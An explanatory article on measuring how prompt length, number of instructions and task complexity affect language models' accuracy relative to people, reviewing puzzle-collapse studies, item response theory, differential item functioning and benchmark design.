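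Most of this difference comes from the first twist, which lowered people's log-odds by 1.70 and GPT-4's by 0.80. The second and third twists together lowered them by similar amounts, 0.46 for people and 0.43 for GPT-4. The first drop is partly due to the mix of puzzles. With one twist, 28% of people's answers were to puzzles with unfamiliar symbols instead of letters, compared with 16% of GPT-4's, and people did much worse on these. Lewis and Mitchell left symbols out of the two hardest levels, so scores there are probably higher than they would be with symbols. The mix matters less when comparing no twists with three, because symbol puzzles made up only 14% of people's answers and 2% of GPT-4's with no twists, and people's accuracy there was about the same with every alphabet.

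The answer key may also explain some of the drop. Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who wrote the original puzzles, used their own judgment to decide which answers were correct. If the string is l k j i, one solver might change the last letter, i, and another the letter that comes latest in the alphabet, l. Puzzles with more twists leave more room for such disagreement. Participants received a fixed $7 for 14 puzzles, so they had little reason to spend ten minutes on a hard one. The models were old and had no reasoning step, so this result may not hold for newer ones.

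### The reported collapse

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of the three puzzles above and of Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times, and a program checked every move.

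On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, all of them scored close to zero. The reasoning models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which their scores fell to almost zero, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. Putting a step-by-step solution method in the prompt made almost no difference. The paper concluded that the models lack reasoning abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

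Lawsen objected that some of the puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs can't cross the river in a boat that holds three. The original experiment included such puzzles and counted every one as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed them from a revised version, but replied that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

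Lawsen also objected that the answers to the larger Hanoi puzzles were too long for the 64,000-token limit. A move takes about ten tokens, so the limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. The revised Apple paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. But most of the models failed before nine disks, so the limit can't explain the collapse. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models chose to stop early, citing an output in which a model broke off "to avoid making this too long". That doesn't fit the errors Shojaee and colleagues found. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, and saving space wouldn't explain an illegal move.

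Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. This kept the answers short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks. They rarely broke the rules but often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

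Gemini did much better on River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, while its hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. In a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and just repeating this gets all 100 pairs across in 197 trips. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so the solver has to split them up and keep checking who is with whom. So the number of steps is a poor measure of complexity when the steps repeat.

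### How small errors add up

Scores can drop suddenly as puzzles get longer even if the model is equally good at every move. As with lists of instructions, if errors are independent, a model that gets each move right with probability p completes all L moves with probability p^L. If p is 99.73%, the model would solve 84% of six-disk puzzles, 50% of eight-disk puzzles and 6% of ten-disk puzzles, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

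*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first few moves of a ten-disk puzzle, then for more and more. The researchers numbered the disks in random order so that models couldn't recite a familiar solution. Accuracy fell in line with a formula for how small random errors build up, and the paper concluded that the collapse was not a failure of reasoning.

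Apple's figures suggest this is only part of the explanation. If the first error with eight disks comes at about move 40, the error rate is roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve five-disk puzzles only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost all of them. Each move therefore seems to get harder as the number of disks grows. *A model of errors in transformers* couldn't have detected this, because it used ten disks throughout.

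Shojaee and colleagues rejected the idea that random sampling caused the errors. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the eight-disk puzzles at temperature zero, compared with 18.2% with sampling. This is good evidence that sampling was not the cause, but a model can also make small errors at temperature zero, whenever the wrong token has the highest probability.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on nine kinds of puzzle, each at five or more levels of complexity. The nine included three of Apple's four puzzles.

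GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro solved River Crossing consistently, while the other models often failed from the second level onwards. GPT-5 Pro also got furthest on Checker Jumping, but it failed the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, which only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved. Across all the puzzles, GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Newer models therefore collapse at a later level on some puzzles, but the average for all six models still fell sharply between the third and fourth levels.

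The experiment has one of the problems Lawsen raised. The token limit didn't increase for larger puzzles, and any answer too long for it counted as a collapse. The marking program also failed any answer with a formatting mistake. This may be why four of the six models failed even the easiest Sudoku, which they had to return as a string of 81 characters.

The size of a puzzle's search space can be a misleading measure of its difficulty. The Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, far more than most of the other puzzles, yet every model solved its first three levels. The prompts listed the moves that had scrambled the cube, so a solver only had to undo them in reverse order, without any search.

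*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested models on 300 logic puzzles. GPT-5.2 did best, solving 81 (27%) at its highest reasoning setting. With no reasoning, it solved one. At the highest setting, 35% of its attempts ended in a technical failure, such as a timeout, before it gave an answer, and it solved about 42% of the puzzles it answered. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none. Many of the larger puzzles went unsolved, but the tested models are at least nine months old, and the leading models of late 2026 may well solve more of them.

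### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

None of these puzzle experiments tested people. Other research has compared which questions people and models get wrong on tasks whose complexity is harder to measure. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 short problems to eight models and 120 people, each of whom answered 40. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for something. In one problem, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. Solvers choose whether this was because Alec jumped up in front of everyone or because Alec's phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but a reader can't tell from the problem's form how difficult it is.

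After Arthur controlled for prompt length, the share of models that got a problem right correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who got it right. On problems that at least three-quarters of the models got right, people were right 84.6% of the time. On problems that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong, people were right only 48.7% of the time, about what they would get by tossing a coin. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning rather than reciting memorised answers. These errors could also mean that some problems are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which would lower both models' and people's scores on those problems.

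Arthur also compared how many tokens the models wrote with how long people took to answer. Longer problems take longer to read, so this comparison also controls for length. The correlations for the seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. Even the highest accounts for only about 30% of the variation in people's response times. The one non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3, had a correlation of 0.20, not significantly lower than the 0.33 of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Averaging 25 runs raised gpt-oss-20b's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, so part of the mismatch came from random variation between runs.

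The method comes from *The Cost of Thinking Is Similar Between Large Reasoning Models and Humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025), which found a similar relationship across seven kinds of reasoning task. Critics have questioned whether the length of a model's written reasoning measures its effort, and whether such correlations show that people and models solve problems in the same way.

A correlation also can't show whether people or models lose more accuracy on hard questions. Suppose people's accuracy falls from 90% on the easiest questions to 80% on the hardest, and a model's falls from 90% to 30%. If the same questions are hard for both, the correlation could be perfect, even though the model's accuracy falls by six times as many points.

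A test that is harder for people is sometimes easier for models. Shojaee and colleagues note that people did better on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. The researchers suggest that the models' training data may have included more of the 2024 questions.

Training data also seems to matter more than complexity in a test of grammar. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked models and 160 people for the plurals of invented words, such as "nandy". They used 30 words in each of four languages and scored each language's complexity by counting grammatical features. The table ranks the models' accuracy and omits their percentages.

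| Language | Complexity score | Speakers | People's accuracy | Models' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.29 | 1.5 billion | 84.8% | 2 |
| Spanish | 0.41 | 488 million | 95.7% | 1 |
| Catalan | 0.42 | 8 million | 90.9% | 4 |
| Greek | 0.49 | 12 million | 94.8% | 3 |

Spanish and Catalan are almost equally complex by this measure, but Spanish has about 60 times as many speakers and presumably far more training text. The models did significantly worse in Catalan than in Spanish, while the difference between Catalan and Spanish speakers could be due to chance. English speakers did worst, although their language had the lowest complexity score. Some of the English words resembled ones with irregular plurals, and people wrote "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", as in "fungi".

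Four languages are too few to separate the effects of complexity and community size reliably. The complexity score also covers the whole grammar, including verb tenses, although the test was only about plurals. The researchers' statistical analysis even predicts that, if two languages have equally many speakers, models will do better in the more complex one. That prediction rests largely on the models' higher score in Greek than in Catalan.

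### Does complexity hurt models more than people?

For older models, the only direct evidence here comes from the letter puzzles, where, in contrast, people's scores fell more than the models' did. This doesn't establish a general rule, because the puzzles are one kind of task and people started from a much higher score.

It is still unclear whether complexity hurts current reasoning models more than it hurts people. The models' scores collapse on some puzzles, but people's might too. Someone who had to list 255 Tower of Hanoi moves without seeing the disks would probably make a mistake. With real disks, they could see the position after every move, which would make the puzzle much easier. A fair experiment would give people and models the same view of the puzzle and the same chance to check their work, then add disks until both began to fail.

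The comparison also changes when models can use tools. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs worked, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that this is like letting a student use software in an exam that tests integration by hand. The program is also a common textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory. A working program shows that the model knows the method, but the original test also required the model to carry it out.

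Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had models carry out every move of a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575. Their system gives a model the current position and asks for one move. It repeats the question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and discards replies with warning signs such as a wrong format. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right move wins with probability

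1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If a model got each move right 99% of the time, it would make its first mistake after about 100 moves without voting. Requiring a lead of three votes for each move would give it a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of four would raise that to 99%. The real system used relatively small models that don't reason before answering, and it finished without a mistake. A person making one move a second would need 12 days without sleep to finish the puzzle.

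This works because the researchers could define the steps in advance and the models usually got each one right. Voting can't help when the models choose a wrong move more often than the right one. In River Crossing with five pairs and a boat that holds three, a crossing can look sensible but bring the puzzle no closer to a solution, so most votes may go to it.

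## Separating the effects of length, number and complexity

In most benchmarks, the long items also have more instructions and need more steps. If models fail more often on long items, the cause could be the length, the number of instructions or the number of steps. Harada and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier benchmark, ComplexBench. Models scored lower on its prompts with more instructions, but those prompts were also more complex because they linked the instructions in chains or nested one inside another.

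### A correlation with several possible causes

*IGENBENCH* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image-generating models on 600 requests for infographics, such as a bubble chart of the most visited websites. A language model checked each picture against a list of yes-or-no questions. The longer the prompt, the lower the models' average accuracy tended to be, with a correlation of −0.57 across the 600 requests.

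Each prompt ended with the data for the chart. A chart with 40 values needs a longer prompt than one with five, but it also gives the model more bars to draw and more labels to spell. The length of the data alone had a correlation of −0.56 with accuracy, and Tang and colleagues conclude that the amount of data is the main source of difficulty. That is plausible, but the correlations would look much the same if the difficulty came from the length of the prompt. A test could separate the two explanations by requesting the same chart in more words, or a chart with more values in the same number of words.

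Even when test designers try to change only a prompt's length, they can add requirements. TIIF-Bench, another test of image models, has a short and a long version of each prompt. In one pair, the short version asks for a cup to the left of a pig, and the long version adds that the cup is ceramic or porcelain and that the scene is still. In *Imag-Eval*, Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque (2026) counted such additions as extra requirements and found them in more than 90% of the pairs they analysed. Their count includes details that a marker might never check, such as whether a scene looks still, but a ceramic cup is certainly a new requirement.

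### Testing every combination

A factorial design avoids this problem by testing every combination of the characteristics. For the baker's problem, a tester could write short and long versions, each with few or many instructions and few or many arithmetic steps. That makes eight versions of every problem. The table shows invented scores for one model.

| Task | Instructions | Short | Long | Change |
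|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Few | 96% | 94% | −2 |
| Simple | Many | 90% | 88% | −2 |
| Complex | Few | 80% | 66% | −14 |
| Complex | Many | 74% | 60% | −14 |

The main effect of a characteristic is the average change in score it causes across all combinations. The four short versions average 85% and the four long ones 77%, so the main effect of length is −8 points. The same calculation gives −6 points for the number of instructions and −22 for complexity.

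An ordinary benchmark might contain only the short, simple items with few instructions and the long, complex items with many. The model would score 96% on the first group and 60% on the second. Someone who attributed the whole 36-point drop to length would overestimate the effect of length more than fourfold.

The main effect of length is an average over simple and complex tasks, so it also doesn't show that extra length lowers scores by 2 points on simple tasks and by 14 on complex ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one characteristic depends on another. Zhang and colleagues found an interaction between a problem's position in a long prompt and the kind of text around it.

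The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. In the invented table, length lowers scores on complex tasks seven times as much as on simple ones in percentage points, but only about twice as much in log-odds (−0.68 against −0.32). Part of the interaction in percentage points is a ceiling effect.

To compare the model with people, the tester gives people the same eight versions. If the main effect of length on people's scores is −5 points, the model's differential sensitivity to length is −3 points.

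### Putting everything in one equation

Factorial designs need specially written items, but regression, a statistical method, can estimate similar effects from existing items as long as the characteristics don't always rise and fall together. If every long item also has many steps, no calculation can separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of steps.

Separating these effects usually starts with item response theory, which educational testers use to put test-takers' ability and items' difficulty on one scale. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Testers estimate abilities and difficulties together from a record of which items each test-taker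 answered correctly.

A later version of the theory tries to explain why some items are harder. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces it to a 1973 model by Fischer, which calculates an item's difficulty from its properties. With length (L), number of instructions (N) and complexity (C) as the properties, and with people and models in the same data, the equation is

log-odds = ability − difficulty + aL + bN + cC + M(dL + eN + fC)

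where M is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The difficulty term now covers only what the three characteristics don't explain. The weights a, b and c apply to everyone, while d, e and f apply only to models. The weight d is therefore the model's differential sensitivity to length, in log-odds, with the number of instructions and complexity held fixed.

Suppose that L is measured in doublings of length, a is −0.2 and d is −0.5. Suppose also that a person and a model each have an 80% chance of answering an item correctly. If the item doubles in length and nothing else changes, the person's chance falls to 77% and the model's to 67%.

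The extra weights are easier to estimate than the shared ones. A long item might be hard for everyone because its subject is obscure, which could distort a. But if people answered the same item, their scores show how hard it is, and d depends only on whether models do worse on long items than those scores would predict. Other differences between items can still distort d, because a regression holds fixed only the characteristics included in the equation. For example, if the long items are also newer, models may do relatively badly on them because they haven't seen them in training.

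### Looking for the items that behave differently

The same theory can show which items are unusually hard for models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) treats a model as a single test-taker of a given ability and compares its chance of answering each item correctly with the chance predicted from human data for a test-taker of that ability.

An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Testers first used DIF to find items that were unfair to a group of pupils, but one of the groups can also be a language model. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a model answered a 14-item questionnaire while playing various people. Compared with the other items, two about scanning for malware were 1.8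 log-odds "harder" for the model than for real people, meaning that the model was less likely to report scanning. On a yes-or-no question, a shift of that size would lower a 50% chance to 14%.

DIF can also show effects of wording that an average hides. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how hard the same items were for language models in English and in translation. On average, 48.3% of items showed significant DIF across ten languages on MGSM, a translated set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8% did across six languages on MMLU. The comparison allowed for general differences between languages, so these items had become easier or harder relative to the rest of the test. Some of the shifts may come from translation errors, which would affect people too.

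An item flagged for DIF can still be a good one. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) examined 42,180 items from American state tests in English and mathematics. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the tests were supposed to cover. If two groups of pupils are equally good at mathematics overall but one has learned less geometry, the geometry items will show DIF even though they measure what they should. Similarly, an item that needs careful counting could show DIF between models and people and still measure what it should.

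### Many cases in one prompt

Counting the positive reviews in a set of film reviews takes one instruction, but each review adds a judgment to make and more text to read. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tried to separate the effect of the number of judgments from the effect of length. They gave 16 models prompts with 2 to 2,000 cases in eight tasks, such as adding up the answers to arithmetic problems. They used only cases that every model had got right when given one at a time, and counted a response as correct only if the total was exactly right.

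Success rates fell slowly at first as the number of cases increased, then noticeably above 200 cases. At 2,000 cases, every model scored below 20%. To test whether length was responsible, the researchers added seven repetitions of a few short sentences, such as "The grass is green", to each case. This raised the average length from 136 to 326 tokens per case, but success rates for a given number of cases stayed about the same.

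They also made prompts from the longest and the shortest cases. Across all prompts, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of cases and −0.37 with length. Among prompts with the same number of cases, the correlation with length was between −0.05 and +0.12 and was never significant.

The −0.37 correlation between length and success could therefore come entirely from the number of cases. If length has no effect of its own, its correlation with success should be roughly −0.61 times its correlation with the number of cases. A correlation of 0.61 between length and the number of cases would produce the result (0.61 × −0.61 ≈ −0.37), and is plausible for prompts in which each extra case adds text but some cases are much longer than others.

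This is good evidence that the number of cases mattered more than length in these tasks, but weaker evidence that length is harmless. The filler was repetitive and labelled as irrelevant, so models could easily ignore it. The researchers also left the most expensive models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, out of the experiment with filler. With only two cases, almost every attempt succeeds, so length could have little effect. The results from the middle of the range are more informative, and the correlations there were still close to zero (−0.01 at 100 cases and +0.06 at 200).

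More cases mean more chances to make a mistake, as with long lists of instructions. If errors were independent, a model that judged 99.9% of reviews correctly would get all 2,000 reviews in a prompt right only 14% of the time. The real errors were not independent. When Grok 4 Fast had to list its judgments, its failed attempts contained an average of 117 wrong judgments. A person who counted 2,000 reviews would probably also get the total wrong, but Chen and colleagues tested only models.

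### Image prompts of the same length

Imag-Eval separates length from content more thoroughly. Its 1,140 prompts ask for scenes with particular objects, colours, sizes, positions, emotions and written signs. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque define a prompt's compositional load as the number of objects plus the number of requirements. A requirement about colour, size or position counts more if it applies to more objects.

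The study first compared easy, medium and hard prompts, with about 100 at each level, all between 50 and 77 tokens long. The average lengths of the three levels differed by only about four tokens, and the numbers of nouns and prepositions were similar. The six image models still did worse on most skills as the prompts got harder.

Then they put length and load into one regression. The weights in the table are in standard deviations, so −0.36 means that, with length held fixed, accuracy was 0.36 standard deviations lower for each increase of one standard deviation in load.

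| What the image had to get right | Weight of length | Weight of load |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| Positions | +0.03 | −0.19 |
| Relative sizes | +0.04 | −0.19 |
| Colours | −0.01 | −0.13 |
| Emotions | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Complete, plausible objects | +0.07 | +0.02 |

For the first four skills, load had a clear effect, but the analysis detected no effect of length. For emotions, longer prompts led to more mistakes in faces, while load had no measurable effect. Both length and load increased errors in written signs.

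Length and load still rose together in this data. Researchers measure the overlap with the variance inflation factor, which for two characteristics with correlation r is

1 / (1 − r²)

The published values range from 2.8 to 3.5, which implies a correlation of 0.80 to 0.85 between length and load. This correlation makes the margins of error 1.7 to 1.9 times as wide as they would be if the two were unrelated, so the regression could have missed a small effect of length. The comparison of prompts with similar lengths doesn't have this weakness, and it supports the same conclusion.

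The measure of load adds objects and requirements together, so it can't separate the number of instructions from complexity. The results also come from models that draw, and nobody asked people to draw the same scenes.

### Puzzles and exams that people also took

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, compared what makes an item hard for models with what makes it hard for people. Each of their 200 Dutch puzzles gives three short clues to one word. For example, the clues to *advocaat* are a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. Three people answered each puzzle and got 54% right on average. GPT-5.6 Sol got 88.8% right. The table shows how strongly features of the puzzles correlated with accuracy, with the models' results averaged.

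| Feature | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| How common the answer is | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Entries on the answer's Wikipedia page | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Views of the Wikipedia pages behind the clues | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| How common the clue words are | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Average length of the clues | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Length of the answer | −0.13 | −0.14 |

Familiar answers were easier for both models and people, and clue length had no significant effect on either. But all the clues are a few words long, so this isn't evidence about long texts. The differences between the columns are also hard to interpret, because human accuracy on each puzzle comes from only three answers and the resulting noise pushes correlations towards zero. The difference between 0.45 and 0.34 therefore doesn't show that rare words reduce accuracy more for models than for people.

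Longer input can also help. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10% of the puzzles when given one clue, 63% with two and 88% with all three. Each clue lengthens the prompt but also rules out wrong answers. Van Noord and Voors suggest repeating this experiment with people.

Medical exams have longer questions and more of them. In *In-depth analysis of ChatGPT's performance based on specific signaling words and phrases*, ChatGPT answered 2,351 practice questions for the American medical licensing exam and got 55.8% right. The correlation between its accuracy and the number of characters in the question was −0.01. *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT's Performance in 3000 USMLE-Style Questions* found a correlation of −0.08 on a similar set. The questions ChatGPT got wrong averaged 1,346 characters and those it got right 1,304, a difference of about seven words. The difference was statistically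 significant, but length accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

*Sailing the Seven Seas* tested ChatGPT on 300 questions from each of six national licensing exams. ChatGPT tended to answer longer questions less accurately in the Italian exam (correlation −0.18) and the French exam (−0.12). Each correlation was calculated within a single exam, so differences in language can't explain it, but the longer questions may also have covered harder medical topics.

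Each of the 2,351 questions also had a difficulty rating based on how well human users had done. Longer questions were slightly easier for people, with correlations between length and difficulty of −0.09 in characters and −0.13 in words. Length thus seems to have helped people slightly but not ChatGPT. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because ChatGPT answered each question only once, which gives a much noisier measure than a rating that combines many people's answers. A fair comparison would put both sets of answers into one equation, along with the subject and the number of reasoning steps.

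Complexity seems to have hurt people more than language models on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate schools. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) used GRE questions with one, two or three blanks to fill, and mathematics questions labelled medium or hard. People's accuracy fell significantly as difficulty rose, while the models' accuracy did not clearly fall. This could be a ceiling effect if all the questions were easy for the models.

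### People and models in the same equation

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used a regression close to the equation with extra weights. People and models judged whether "if" sentences were true, and the regression included all their answers, treating each model as one more participant. The extra weight for models was significant, so changing the type of prompt affected models and people differently. Pantelidou and colleagues used the same kind of regression for the plurals of invented words, with an extra weight for each language. These weights are for prompt type and language, not length.

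Sometimes a study lacks the human scores needed for a comparison. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) tested whether models could work out who a chain of personal relations refers to. As complexity rose from level 3 to level 6, the average accuracy of five models fell from 93.0% to 82.4%, and complexity had a regression weight of −0.43. People did the task only at level 3, the easiest level, so no statistical method can estimate how much their accuracy would have fallen at level 6.

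Another way to hold an item's characteristics fixed is to compare different attempts at the same item. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) did this to study effort instead of accuracy. In one of its datasets, on 58 items that both groups attempted, the slope between success and effort was +0.47 for people and −0.50 for reasoning models, a difference of −0.97 (models minus people). Length can't explain this difference, because an item's text is the same in every attempt compared.

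### Answers that aren't independent

The Dutch puzzle experiment gave each model 200 puzzles, each with its clues in all six possible orders, which produced 1,200 answers per model. The usual margin of error assumes that these answers are independent, but a model that gets a puzzle right in one order will probably get it right in the others. For GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 88.8%, the 95% margin would be 1.8 points either way if all 1,200 answers were independent, and 4.4 points if the six answers to each puzzle were always all right or all wrong.

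Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating related answers as a group. If each group has m answers and the correlation between two answers in a group is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 17 questions about the same passage and a correlation of 0.5, the correct standard error is three times the usual one. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models' scores, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for cases in which the ratio was more than three. Van Noord and Voors accounted for the correlation differently, by repeatedly drawing 200 puzzles at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping each puzzle's six answers together.

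Matched variants of a problem also form a group, and treating their answers as independent gives the wrong margins of error. A hundred problems in eight versions give 800 answers, but there are still only a hundred problems, so the true margin on the average score is wider than the calculated one. The true margin on the change between two versions can be narrower, because subtracting one result from the other cancels out each problem's own difficulty.

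Items that a benchmark lists separately can still form groups. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) found that models tended to succeed or fail on the same items more often than chance would produce. When the researchers weighted the items differently to account for this, scores changed by up to 10% and some models moved by as many as five places in a ranking of 14.

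Prompts can also be related to each other. In *BT-APE*, Zadenoori, Alhoshan and colleagues (2026) had small models improve a prompt step by step, and found that longer and grammatically more complex prompts tended to do worse. Successive prompts in a run are edits of each other, so the statistical model gave each run its own baseline. The regressions on "if" sentences and invented plurals likewise gave each participant and each item its own baseline.

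Small samples cause further problems. If a model gets all 20 questions on a test right, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is absurd. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. DIF estimates can go wrong in a similar way. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) reports a shift of 76.61 log-odds for one exam question, although a shift of 5 would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to more than 99%. Values like this usually appear when almost everyone in one group gets the question right, because the estimate then has no upper limit.

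How a tester should group the answers depends on the conclusion they want to draw. They need many items to show that GPT-5.6 Sol is sensitive to length, and they also need many models and many people to show that language models in general are more sensitive than people. If nine models answer 10,000 items each, the sample still contains only nine models, and the effective sample is smaller if several come from the same company.

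## Building a test that controls for these effects

Before writing any questions, a test designer has to decide which input characteristics are relevant to the ability being tested. Length is relevant in a test of reading contracts, because real contracts are long and readers have to find the right clause. A long introduction to an algebra question only adds reading. The designer can then vary the relevant characteristics and keep the others within fixed limits, such as those in the table.

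| Characteristic | Test of algebra | Test of reading contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Everyday words, apart from mathematical terms | Legal language, as in real contracts |
| Clarity | One possible reading | One defensible answer, even if the language is difficult |
| Length | 20 to 60 words | Varies from 2 to 50 pages |
| Number of instructions | Two: solve the problem and give a number | Two: answer the question and name the clause |
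| Complexity | Varies from two to six steps | Varies from one clause to three that refer to each other |

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to define precisely in advance what they want to measure, and to measure its components separately. For example, reading a contract involves finding the relevant clause and understanding it. A test designer can ask each question twice, once with the whole contract in the prompt and once with only the relevant clause. The difference between the scores shows how much of the difficulty lies in finding the clause.

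### Writing the items and trying them on people

A program can check the limits on words and instructions, but someone has to write out a solution to count its steps. Precise language also seems to help. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues analysed 132,000 prompt variants and linked stable scores to exact technical terms and explicit directions. They also found that prompts with higher average scores had more stable scores, which could partly be a ceiling effect.

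This advice can backfire when a test compares models with people. A technical term may make an instruction clear to a model but confuse a reader who never learned it. For example, "find the quotient" is precise, but more people know the word "divide," which means the same thing here.

The next step is to have several competent people answer each item and explain how they understood it. Suppose half of all readers interpret a question one way and half the other. If the designer keeps questions that at least three of four people get right, as Humanity's First Exam did, this ambiguous question has a 31% chance of being kept. If at least eight of ten must get it right, the chance falls to 5%. A clear question that 90% of people can answer would be kept 93% of the time under the stricter rule.

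It's better to discard an item because readers disagree about what it means than because they get it wrong. Discarding every item that people get wrong would remove hard items as well as unclear ones, and bias the test in people's favour. People who didn't take part in this screening should then provide the human scores.

A language model can write the matched variants, but some will be faulty. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues had people check thousands of reworded instructions, and the checkers accepted about 90% for one benchmark and 84% for another. The researchers concluded that checking by hand was unnecessary. Skipping the check is reasonable when reporting an average over 200 rewordings, which a few faulty ones hardly change, but risky when reporting the lowest score, which may well come from a faulty rewording.

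Ivanova also recommends control conditions, such as leaving out the question to see whether the model still selects the same answer, which would suggest that it is using a shortcut.

### Choosing between the average, the best and the worst

A tester who uses several wordings needs a way to combine the scores. The table shows invented results for two models, each tested on five wordings of the same instruction.

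| | Five scores | Average | Best | Worst | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90, 88, 70, 62, 60 | 74% | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Model B | 80, 79, 78, 77, 76 | 78% | 80% | 76% | 4 points |

A company that wants to sort customer emails with one fixed prompt should choose model A, because it can use the wording that scored 90%. For a chatbot whose users write their own prompts, model B is safer. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best score for the first kind of user and the average for developers presenting a new model. For a product that has to do well on many tasks, they propose a combined score:

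combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

This gives model A 0.90 × 0.84, or about 76%, and model B 0.80 × 0.98, or about 78%.

The highest score among several wordings tends to be too high. If 16 wordings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average, through luck alone. The tester should therefore choose the wording using one set of items and report its score on another. The International Network suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning the prompt on 70% to 80% of the items, and reserving the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls tuning and reporting on the same items one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

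The same guide suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risks. The worst case is the lowest-scoring wording in a test of medical advice, but the highest-scoring wording in a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because a determined attacker would look for that wording.

The worst score can be far below the others. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with its worst prompt and 55% with its best. The highest and lowest scores tend to become more extreme as the tester adds wordings, but percentiles don't. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the 95th percentile to estimate what an expert prompt writer could achieve, the median for typical performance and the 5th percentile for a user with no experience of writing prompts.

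### Paying for more wordings or more items

Suppose that a model's score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points. A test with only one wording then has a standard error of at least 4 points, however many items it includes, because every item shares the same lucky or unlucky wording. If the tester draws k wordings at random and uses n different items in total, the standard error of the average is

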